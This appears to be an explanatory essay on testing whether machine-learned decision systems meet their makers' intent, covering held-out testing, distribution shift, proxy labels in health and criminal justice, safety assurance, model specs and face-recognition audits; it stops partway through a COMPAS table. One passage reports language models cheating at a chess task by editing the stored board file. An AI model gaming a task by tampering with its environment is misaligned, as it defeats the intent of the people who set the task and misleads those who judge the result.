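# Whether learned decisions meet their specified intent: familiar cases, novel cases, and validation as data are added

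## How a decision rule is learned from data and tested

A machine-learned decision system is a computer program that learns its decision rule from examples. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients who need extra care, banks to screen loan applicants, and driverless cars to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. Language models also learn from examples how to reply. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule. Machine learning is useful when nobody can write it. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook, points out that people recognise objects without effort but cannot spell out the rules they use. Developers therefore collect examples with the right answers attached, and a computer searches for a rule that fits them.

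A system's specified intent is what its makers or users have stated its decisions should achieve, including all conditions and exceptions. A programmer can write an exception directly into ordinary code, but a learned rule is shaped by the makers' intent only through the examples, the answers attached to them, and the score that the search tries to improve. The makers therefore have to test whether the decisions meet the specified intent. The result may differ between cases that resemble the examples and cases that do not, and it may change each time the makers add data and retrain.

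### Fitting a rule to past loans

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default, and it has records of 60,000 past loans. (The numbers are invented, but the setting is ordinary. US bank regulators issue guidance on the risks of banks' models, most recently the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).) Each record holds the borrower's income and debt at the time of application. These are the two features, the facts that the prediction may use. Each record also holds a label, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted within two years and 0 otherwise. The target is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, which here is default within two years.

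A model is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns features into a prediction. A very small model could compute a score s = a + b × debt − c × income and convert it into a probability of default, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose debt and income are in thousands of dollars, and a = −2, b = 0.08 and c = 0.03. An applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $10,000 has a score of −2.4 and a predicted default probability of 8.3%. If the applicant owed $15,000, the probability would rise to 11.9%.

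The values of a, b and c come from fitting, also called training. Fitting requires a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each prediction once the outcome is known. One simple choice is the squared difference between prediction and label. A prediction of 8.3% then has a loss of about 0.007 if the borrower repays and about 0.84 if the borrower defaults. The computer starts from arbitrary values, averages the loss over the training loans, changes the three numbers slightly in whatever direction lowers the average, and repeats until no small change lowers it further. Neural networks are trained in much the same way, but with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Anything missing from both the data and the loss function has no influence on the result. If the lender also wants to avoid pushing borrowers into hardship, but the records contain nothing about hardship, that aim does not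 affect the values of a, b and c.

### From a prediction to a decision

Whether to lend depends on what the decision-maker values and which actions are available, as well as on the 8.3% probability, according to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. The usual method is to set a threshold, the predicted value at which the decision changes.

Suppose the lender loses $5,000 on a loan that defaults and forgoes $500 of profit when it turns away someone who would have repaid. For an applicant with default probability p, approval has an expected cost of $5,000 × p and refusal has an expected cost of $500 × (1 − p). These costs are equal at p = 500/5,500, or about 9.1%, so the lender should approve applicants below that figure and refuse those above it. Under this rule, it approves the applicant at 8.3% and refuses the one at 11.9%.

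The probability threshold for acting on a prediction can be far from 50%. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. Calling is worthwhile once the probability of fire passes about 1 in 1,500. For a house worth 10,000,000, the threshold is about 1 in 5,000. The same prediction can therefore call for different decisions in the two houses, and a system whose model predicts well can still make bad decisions if its threshold was set for another user's costs.

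### Training, validation and test data

Counting the lender's model's mistakes on the loans used to fit it makes the model look more accurate than it is, and for some models the count is useless. Suppose a rule finds the past borrower closest to the applicant in income and debt and copies that borrower's outcome. For any loan in the training data, the closest past borrower is the person who took out that loan, so the rule makes no mistakes there, provided no two borrowers share the same income and debt but differ in outcome. The rule will often be wrong about new applicants, because if one borrower defaulted after an illness, it predicts default for every applicant whose finances are closest to that borrower's.

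The same thing happens in milder form whenever someone picks the best of many rules. Suppose 1,000 rules decide by coin flip and are each scored on the same 20 loans. Each has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, so around 20 of them will reach that score. The best of them will look accurate but will be right only about half the time on new loans. Fitting also picks the best-scoring rule from a huge number of candidates, so part of that rule's score is luck.

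The remedy is to keep some cases out of fitting. Our lender might divide its 60,000 loans as follows:

- 30,000 training loans, which the computer uses to fit each version of the model;
- 10,000 validation loans, which the lender uses to choose between versions, for example between the three-number formula and a neural network;
- 20,000 test loans, which the lender uses once, to judge the version it has chosen.

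The validation and test loans together are held-out data. For any single version, the error on the validation loans is a fair estimate of its error on new cases. But when the lender picks the version with the lowest validation error, the choice depends partly on luck, so that version's validation error is too low, though usually by much less than its training error. A fair estimate needs cases that had no part in the choice, which is why the test loans are kept separate. Seldin stresses that a lender that looks at the test score, dislikes it and switches to another model has turned its test data into validation data, whatever the file is called. In the worst case, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), held-out data used repeatedly in this way loses its guarantee fairly quickly.

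How to divide the cases between training and testing is partly a matter of judgment, because both need enough of them. A single test loan gives an error of either 0% or 100%, and a single training loan gives a model that predicts the same outcome for everyone. Where data are scarce, people often use cross-validation. They cut the data into, for example, ten parts, train ten times with a different part left out each time, and average the ten errors on the parts left out. Seldin calls the standard version a fairly robust heuristic without theoretical guarantees. A random split suits cases with no meaningful order, but a lender that will use its model on next year's applicants learns more about how it will perform by training on earlier loans and testing on later ones.

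Practitioners mostly test a fitted model on held-out data rather than seek a mathematical guarantee in advance that it will do well on new cases. This is partly because such guarantees may require trillions of examples for deep neural networks, which in practice often do well with thousands, according to *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

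### How many test cases one model needs

Suppose the model and the threshold are now fixed, and the lender has n test loans that played no part in fitting or choosing. Each decision scores 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong, and the average is the test error. The lender really wants the true error, the average over all the applicants that the same source could ever supply. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits the chance that the two are far apart:

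P( |test error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here ε is the largest gap the lender will tolerate, and δ is the risk it accepts of a larger one. Requiring the right-hand side to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a gap of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a 5% risk (δ = 0.05), ln(2/δ) is ln 40, or about 3.689, and 2ε² is 0.0002. Dividing the first by the second gives about 18,400 test cases, so the lender's 20,000 are slightly more than enough.

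Dive into Deep Learning gives other figures for what looks like the same question. It gets roughly 15,000 test examples by guarding against the test error missing the true error in only one direction. It gets 10,000 by treating the average as normally distributed and assuming the least favourable true error, 50%. If the true error is near 5%, the normal approximation gives only about 1,900. Hoeffding's figure is the cautious one because it holds for any true error and any sample size.

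The formula for n does not include the number of features or adjustable values in the model, so testing a neural network takes no more cases than testing the three-number formula. Halving ε to half a percentage point multiplies n by four, to about 73,800. The guarantee covers only the average over all applicants. If 300 of the test loans went to self-employed people, the margin for that group, found by solving the same formula for ε, would be nearly 8 percentage points either way.

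### When future cases differ from test cases

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent of one another and come from the same source as the cases the system will meet in use. Statisticians call such cases "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. If the test cases are not independent, n overstates the evidence. In the extreme, 20,000 copies of one loan hold no more information than one loan. If the test cases come from a different source, the test error may be a precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and more test cases from that source will not help.

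Two terms make the second failure easier to describe. The distribution of cases is how often each kind of case occurs, and the support is the set of cases that can occur at all. If the lender starts to receive more applications from people on low incomes, the distribution has changed. If it has only ever lent in dollars to salaried residents and then opens a branch abroad, some new applicants may lie outside the old support, and no test loan bears on them directly. (Whether a new case lies "among" the old ones in a geometric sense is a separate matter.)

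A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Shifts are usually classified by which part of the distribution changes, as in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track students' learning. X denotes the features, Y the label, and P(Y|X) the probability of a label given the features.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
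|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in inputs (covariate shift) | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | More low-income people apply, but the risk at any given income and debt is as before |
| Shift in label frequency (label shift) | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Defaults double, but defaulters have the same mix of incomes and debts as before |
| Shift in the relation (concept drift) | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | Interest rates rise, and the same income and debt now carry a higher risk |

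A shift in inputs can raise a model's error rate even if the relation it learned still holds. Suppose the lender's model errs on 4% of applicants with higher incomes and 20% of those with lower incomes. With nine higher-income applicants for every lower-income one, its overall error is 5.6%. If the mix moves to half and half, the error rises to 12%, although neither the model nor anyone's behaviour has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the starker example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

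Under label shift, the approval threshold no longer matches the real risk. If the overall default rate goes from 5% to 10%, as in the table, the odds of default roughly double for every applicant, and the applicant whom the model puts at 8.3% has a real risk of about 16%. The model's output is still 8.3%, so the lender keeps approving loans that it should refuse given its own costs. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what the model is trained to estimate. The table's categories are idealised, and a recession would probably bring all three changes at once.

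Sometimes the system causes the shift. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose data link Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts making decisions on that basis, applicants have a reason to buy Oxfords, and the shoes stop predicting repayment. No test on past loans could have revealed this, because past applicants had not chosen their shoes to influence the lender.

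### Two meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, validation usually means scoring a model on held-out data. Engineers use the word more broadly, to mean checking whether the finished system serves its purpose for the people who depend on it. Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems*, take this broader meaning from a standard of the engineering body IEEE and sum it up as whether "the right product was built". They explicitly distinguish it from testing how well a model generalises. Verification is narrower, because it checks the system against its written requirements without checking whether those requirements are right.

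In the 90 papers that Myllyaho and colleagues reviewed, developers validated whole systems through trials, simulation, expert opinion and tests centred on the model. Only a few of the papers reported checks that continued after deployment, which is when a shift would show. Real-world trials can also be very long. The review cites an estimate that it would take 275 million test miles to show that a fully autonomous car is less prone to fatal accidents than human drivers.

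The lender's system could pass its held-out test and verification but fail the third check. Suppose its test error is low on 20,000 fresh loans, and verification confirms that it meets the written requirements to reply within two seconds and refuse any loan whose predicted risk exceeds 9.1%. The loans run for five years, but the label covers only the first two. If many borrowers default in the fourth year, the lender loses money.

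## From a stated purpose to a training target

The lender whose label covered only the first two years of a five-year loan made its mistake when it turned the aim of making sound loans into a column of ones and zeros. It then fitted and tested its model correctly.

If the lender never said that it wanted to spare borrowers hardship, a model that causes hardship can still meet the specified intent, even if the lender regrets the result. Fixing an incomplete statement therefore requires more thought about what the lender wants. Even when the statement is complete, each step between it and the learned rule can leave out a different part of it.

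| Step | The lender's version | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lend profitably without pushing borrowers into hardship | Aims that nobody puts into words |
| Written requirement | Refuse any loan with a default risk above 9.1% | Hardship, because the requirement mentions only default |
| Target | Default within two years | Defaults in years three to five |
| Loss function | Squared difference between prediction and label, averaged over loans | The size of the loan, because a $500 loan counts as much as a $50,000 one |
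| Examples | 30,000 past loans | People whom the lender used to refuse, who left no repayment records |
| Learned rule | A formula in income and debt | The reason for a pattern, because a rule can fit these loans by accident |

Fitting uses only the examples and the loss function, so anything the lender leaves out when it chooses the target stays out unless someone notices and adds it back.

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2023), Coston, Kawakami and colleagues borrow the term "validity" from the social sciences and call a predictive algorithm valid if it predicts what people think it predicts. Their example is criminal justice, where developers often train models of reoffending on records of re-arrest. Arrest rates differ by race even for some crimes that people of different races commit about equally often, so a model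 that predicts re-arrest accurately can still predict reoffending poorly. Coston and colleagues treat validity as a precondition for fairness, since equalising errors between groups helps little if the model predicts the wrong quantity.

One way to check a training target is to test whether the model's scores also predict a related outcome. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare staff decide which reports to investigate, scores the risk that a child will be removed from home. Researchers showed that children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital care for an injury, and took this as support for using removal as a stand-in for harm. But a stand-in can track the intended quantity well across a whole population and still distort it for one group.

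### A health programme that predicted cost

Health systems run care-management programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many hospitals use commercial software to score patients and find those who need help most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used algorithm for this task. Its purpose was to find patients in need, and its training target was patients' future health care costs. Cost is a convenient target because hospitals and insurers already record it and sick people generally cost more.

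The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score from the algorithm. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally sick, but the Black patients were considerably sicker, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the algorithm treated the lower spending as lower need.

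An ordinary test would miss this, as an invented example shows. Two patients are equally ill, and full treatment for either would cost $10,000 a year. The first receives all of it. The second has trouble getting appointments and receives 70% of it, at a cost of $7,000. A perfect predictor of cost gives them scores of $10,000 and $7,000, so a programme with a cutoff of $8,000 admits only the first. To be admitted, someone with the second patient's access to care would have to be ill enough to need about $11,400 of treatment, 43% more than the cutoff. The test would find no error because both cost predictions are exactly right. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out that the real algorithm, too, predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients.

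Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if Black and White patients with equal scores were equally sick, the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. Working with the software's manufacturer, they also tried changing the label from cost alone to an index that combined health and cost. This cut the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients at the same score, by 84%.

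*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines which features a model should use in the same kind of programme when the model's label is distorted. Adding a feature could improve the prediction of cost but worsen the selection of sick patients, although developers usually expect extra features to help. For example, distance to the nearest clinic could have this effect because it may predict spending mainly by affecting access to care.

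*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests AEquity, a method for finding distorted labels in small samples. The test used 1,024 patient records, balanced by race and amounting to 3% of the available data, to compare three possible labels: active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs. AEquity identified the label that led to the least bias. A developer could run such a check before training a full model. However, the researchers already knew that this dataset had a problem, so it was an easier test than an unfamiliar dataset would be.

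The original figures of 17.7% and 46.5% come from a study of one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and Obermeyer and colleagues cautioned that their findings might not apply elsewhere, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes. The mechanism could operate wherever access to care is unequal, but the figures are not national estimates.

Even a perfect measure of illness would not measure how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that these algorithms assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but someone can be very ill and gain little from extra appointments. A patient's benefit is the difference between how they would fare in the programme and how they would fare outside it, and hospital records can contain only one of these outcomes.

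### Correct labels for the wrong situation

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that this gap is common in medicine. Labels record what happened to patients under the treatment they actually received. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen under a particular choice, which may differ from the usual one. Tal calls the resulting error target specification bias. (In this name, "target" means the quantity that the decision-maker wants to know, whereas elsewhere here it means the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict.)

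Tal's main example dates from 1995, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana was part of a team developing models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label in the training data was whether the patient died. One learning program learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death, probably because doctors knew asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent such patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them.

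Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of asthmatic patients and 10% of other patients would die under ordinary care. Doctors send every asthmatic patient to intensive care, where 5% of them die. The death rate in the records is then 5% for asthmatic patients and 10% for others. A model that learns these rates perfectly will rank asthmatic patients as the safer group. If the hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send home the patients whose risk without intensive care is highest.

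Let X be the patient's features, I the care received and O the outcome. The model estimates P(O | X), the probability of each outcome when patients like X receive whatever care doctors usually give them. The doctor needs P(O | X, do(I = i)), where do(I = i) means everyone receives the same care i. The two differ here because the choice of care depends on X.

Better labels would not help, because every patient's outcome in this example is already recorded correctly. More records from the same hospital would only make the 5% estimate more precise, and a test on held-out patients would confirm that figure. The 15% does not appear in the data because no asthmatic patient received ordinary care.

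Tal distinguishes this problem from the more familiar ones of errors in data collection, as when a clerk enters a positive test result as negative, and label bias, as when the test itself misses a disease. Better records and better tests reduce these errors. The cost label in the care programme could also be improved, because cost and illness are different kinds of quantity and a hospital can record illness more directly. The pneumonia label was already the right kind of quantity, and choosing a better label would not supply the missing outcomes.

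Reproducing the associations in the data is a fair standard of accuracy for some uses of machine learning. A hospital that wants to forecast how many pneumonia patients will die next year under its present practice needs exactly what the labels record. The standard fails once the hospital uses the prediction to change that practice. Tal argues that even ideal labels are stand-ins for the quantity people want, so a high rate of matches with the labels can overstate a model's accuracy for the decision being made.

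Tal looks for a remedy in metrology, the science of measurement. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of outside disturbance, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists therefore vary the density of atoms in a real clock, calculate how fast it would tick at zero density, and include the uncertainty of that calculation in the clock's stated error. Medicine has fewer ways to do this. To observe asthmatic patients under ordinary care, a hospital would have to withhold treatment it believes they need. It must usually infer the missing outcomes from assumptions about how care affects patients, and any reported accuracy figure should include the uncertainty of those assumptions.

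### Finding the conditions that nobody wrote down

In the pneumonia project, computer scientists and doctors found the problem by talking to each other. Safety engineers try to have such conversations before training begins. Rob Ashmore, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, gives an example from aviation in the University of York's *The importance of intent* (2019). Under one requirement, thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, should be available only while the aircraft is on the ground. The engineers must then decide how the aircraft will detect that it is on the ground.

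Engineers might put a switch on each main landing-gear strut and require both to register weight. But a switch can be damaged, so they also accept a signal from one switch if the wheel beside it is turning fast enough. A crosswind may tilt the aircraft so that it lands on one side only, and on a wet runway that wheel may slide over the water without turning. The requirement doesn't mention broken switches or wet runways, but it is meant to hold in both cases.

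A learned system does not have a separate line of code for each of these conditions. The list is still useful because Ashmore asks developers how the training data represent each case and how the checks on the finished system address it. The answers may be uncomfortable because data on some equipment failures are difficult, and sometimes unethical, to collect.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out a fuller procedure called AMLAS. Its six stages run from the safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. At each stage, engineers record an argument that the system is safe enough, together with the evidence for it. The worked example is a camera system that detects stop signs for a driverless car.

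The engineers begin with the whole vehicle. They ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and how much distance the car needs to brake comfortably in bad conditions. From this analysis they derive three requirements for the detector:

- It must detect any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
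- In each frame, the probability that it reports a stop sign where none exists must be below 1%.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These numbers depend on the rest of the car. At 30 frames per second, a detector just inside the 1% limit could report a nonexistent sign about once every three seconds. That is tolerable only if another component waits for several detections before braking.

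The next stage translates the requirements into something machine-learning developers can score. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a single score that reflects how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well it locates each sign. They require a score of at least 0.90 that holds up under specified levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These levels make 1,728 combinations, so testing each with just 100 images would take 172,800 images.

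Intent can be lost in this translation too. The 95% requirement applies to any stop sign, but mean average precision is an average over many signs. A detector could reach 0.90 and still miss a few unusual signs in nearly every frame that shows them. Testing separately on damaged and partly hidden signs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, so AMLAS includes a separate activity to check that the new requirements preserve the intent of the old ones. Domain experts review the new requirements, or engineers simulate a car whose detector meets them and observe what happens on the road.

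All of this holds only within the operational design domain, the written description of the conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that no established method yet exists for showing that such a description is complete.

### Can anyone specify a pedestrian?

Stop signs have a standard shape and colour, but a pedestrian may be a child in a costume, someone in a wheelchair or a worker half hidden behind a van, and no formula over pixels covers every pedestrian. This is a serious objection to the engineers' approach because, as Ashmore himself notes, developers turn to machine learning when they lack such formulas.

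A requirement can state what the system must achieve without defining the thing it must recognise. For example, "Detect 95% of pedestrians early enough to stop" is testable as long as people can agree on which test images contain pedestrians. Developers can also test properties that link one case to another, without defining "person". If the system detects a person in a clear image, it should still detect the same person when the image is somewhat darker or foggier.

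Another reply is that the examples can specify part of what the system should do. AMLAS treats data requirements as a way to encode system requirements. It requires engineers to show that the data are relevant to the setting where the system will be used, accurately labelled, balanced enough across kinds of case, and complete enough to cover the conditions they have listed.

These replies work, but they leave much of the judgment to the people who label the images. For example, does a person on a scooter or sitting on the kerb count as a pedestrian? If the labelling instructions do not settle this, labellers may disagree, and the model will learn a mixture of their decisions. Paterson and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that training the labellers may be important. The objection therefore rules out a complete formal definition, but not testable requirements. There is still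 a risk that nobody thought to label or test some unusual kind of pedestrian.

### Written intent for language models

AMLAS is designed mainly for models with a narrow task, such as detecting signs. Users may give a language model almost any task, described in ordinary words that leave much unsaid.

Much can depend on what an instruction leaves unsaid. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a chess program too strong for them to beat. OpenAI's model o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and it never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs. The instruction to win did not include "by legal moves", because most people would take that for granted. Since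 the models had no legitimate way to win, these figures do not measure how often they cheat at tasks within their ability.

OpenAI states its general intentions for its models in a public document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised on October 29, 2026. The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where their instructions do not explicitly address a situation, and that they must also remain faithful to human oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within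 both. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that describes two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not foresee, but asking it to use judgment carries another risk, because a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. In the Spec's example, a user is about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but it should not treat its guess about the user's later opinion as a decision the user has already made. When a request is ambiguous, the model should look at the context and, where needed, ask for clarification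 or offer a safer alternative. In the chess experiment, a model that followed this guidance would presumably have told the researchers that it could not win fairly.

Mowshowitz welcomes the discussion of letter and spirit but criticises the new text's examples. In many of them, the considerations all point to the same answer, so they give little guidance for cases in which the values conflict. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, find little independent guidance on how to write such documents and list eight open problems.

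OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models followed an earlier version. Their test has 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific points in the document. In one, a developer has instructed the model to answer every message with a single haiku, and a user asks for three haiku to choose from. The compliant reply is one haiku, because the developer's instruction ranks above the user's. GPT-4o complied in 72% of conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

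These percentages are rough. Guo and Wolfe used simple, everyday requests and did not weight them by importance or by how often they occur in real use. GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model, was also the grader, so some of the responses it graded were its own. For each conversation, the grader received the full Spec and a short note on what would count as compliance. The Spec alone should in theory have been enough, but Guo and Wolfe found that the notes made the grading more accurate. People still had to check an interpretation of the makers' intent for each case, even though the Spec describes that intent at length.

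## Biased outcomes that come from the data

Even if a lender states its intent fully and chooses a sensible target, its model may serve one group of applicants badly because of who appears in the lender's records and how their outcomes came to be recorded. People call such a model biased, but the word has two meanings.

In statistics, bias is systematic error. Unlike random error, it does not balance out over many cases, as Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST. A model that overstates every applicant's risk of default by two percentage points is biased in this sense, although it singles out no group. Unfair treatment concerns how decisions affect people, and US courts recognise two forms of it. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably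 than similar people because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a rule harms one group disproportionately even though it never mentions the trait. Schwartz and colleagues note that regulators and courts have no uniform way of measuring unlawful bias.

A model can be unfair even when its predictions are statistically unbiased as measured against its own labels. The health-cost algorithm predicted cost equally well for Black and White patients but still passed over sick Black patients.

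### Groups that are thin or missing

Fitting lowers the average loss over all the training cases, so a small group has little influence on the rule. Suppose 450 of the lender's 30,000 training loans went to self-employed people, whose income varies so much that one year's figure is a poor predictor of their risk. The fitted formula will suit the other 29,550 borrowers. If it is wrong for 5% of salaried applicants and 25% of self-employed ones, its overall error is 5.3%, which looks acceptable.

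A held-out test from the same records can reveal this problem, but only if the lender scores self-employed applicants as a separate group, which developers call a slice. If the test loans include 300 self-employed borrowers, the normal approximation gives the 25% a margin of about 5 points either way (Hoeffding's more cautious formula gives nearly 8), which leaves little doubt that the model does worse on them. With only 30, the same approximation gives a margin of about 15 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 40%. If there are none, perhaps because the lender always refused such applicants and so never saw whether they would repay, there is nothing to score, and the lender would have to find the gap by comparing its records with the people it plans to serve.

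Face datasets had this problem for years. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined IJB-A, a US government test set of 500 public figures that its makers had designed to be geographically diverse. Only 22 of them (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. A program that misjudged a third of those women would lose about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin tones and their high proportions of women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the photographs through three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. The error rates were as follows:

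| Program | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program erred on 10.7% of women, 12.9% of darker-skinned people, and about a fifth of darker-skinned women. Grouping the results by gender and skin tone separately would have missed the highest of these error rates.

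The European portraits tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the gap by looking separately at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included many people of each skin type. Every error that Microsoft's program made on those portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. The companies did not disclose their training data, so it is an inference that too few examples caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru also thought that skin colour alone might not be responsible, because the training data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a man or a woman.

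The table describes products from 2017, and all three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini, tested the new versions in August 2018 and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates as high as 31% for the same group, according to Communications of the ACM. The contrast shows that the original three companies could reduce the gap, but it does not prove that the audit caused the improvement.

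The improvement may have been limited to labelling gender. *Saving Face* (2020) reported that the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups on this task was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, compared with 19.1 for Clarifai, another supplier. But large gaps remained on other tasks, which suggests companies may fix only what auditors publicly measure.

Collecting more faces does not close every gap between groups either. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which tracks programs that judge whether two photographs show the same person, distinguishes two kinds of error. False matches between different people can be more common in groups that are under-represented in the training data. Missed matches depend heavily on image quality, so they may rise for dark-skinned people in poor light or for very tall people photographed at an angle. Better lighting would reduce those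 errors more than a larger training set would. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* concludes that face recognition has become much more accurate but still performs unevenly across groups, partly because developers can hardly inspect the enormous image collections they train on.

### Faulty labels

Suppose an employer trains a model on its managers' past hiring decisions. Out of 100 qualified men the managers hired 80, and out of 100 equally qualified women they hired 60. A model that copies the managers perfectly will make no errors on held-out applications, because those are also labeled with the managers' decisions. A fairer model that selected 80 of the women would differ from at least 20 of the labels, and each difference would be counted as an error.

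Scoring men and women separately would not help, because the copying model matches the managers' decisions without error in both groups. The hiring rates of 80% for men and 60% for women would be a warning, but they cannot show whether the managers were prejudiced or the women were less qualified. To find out, the employer needs a judgment independent of those managers. For example, it could ask new assessors to review a sample of old applications with the names removed.

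Labels can also be wrong when the outcome is harder to observe in one group, even if no one's prejudice affected the individual records. Re-arrest records, the usual stand-in for reoffending, miss everyone who reoffends without being caught. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

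Suppose 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and the police catch half of the reoffenders in the first and three-quarters in the second. The records will show rates of 20% and 30%. A model that learns these rates will score people in the second neighbourhood as more dangerous, and a test on held-out records will confirm both figures. (If the police then patrol the second neighbourhood more heavily, the gap in the records may grow.) A model that gave the true figure of 40% for both would appear to overstate the risk by 20 percentage points in the first and 10 in the second, so the developers would probably reject it.

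Groups with little data and bad labels therefore need different checks. Testing more cases and breaking the results down into smaller groups can reveal a group for which the model performs poorly. But if the labels are bad, these tests only measure more precisely how well the model agrees with them.

### The COMPAS dispute

People can accept the same labels and still disagree about whether a model is biased, because they are measuring different errors. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made the score, replied that it was not.

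ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Its counts give these results:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of everyone arrested again | 51% | 39% |
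| False-positive rate (FPR): share of those not arrested again who had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate (FNR): share of those arrested again who had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of those with a medium or high score who were arrested again | 63% | 59% |

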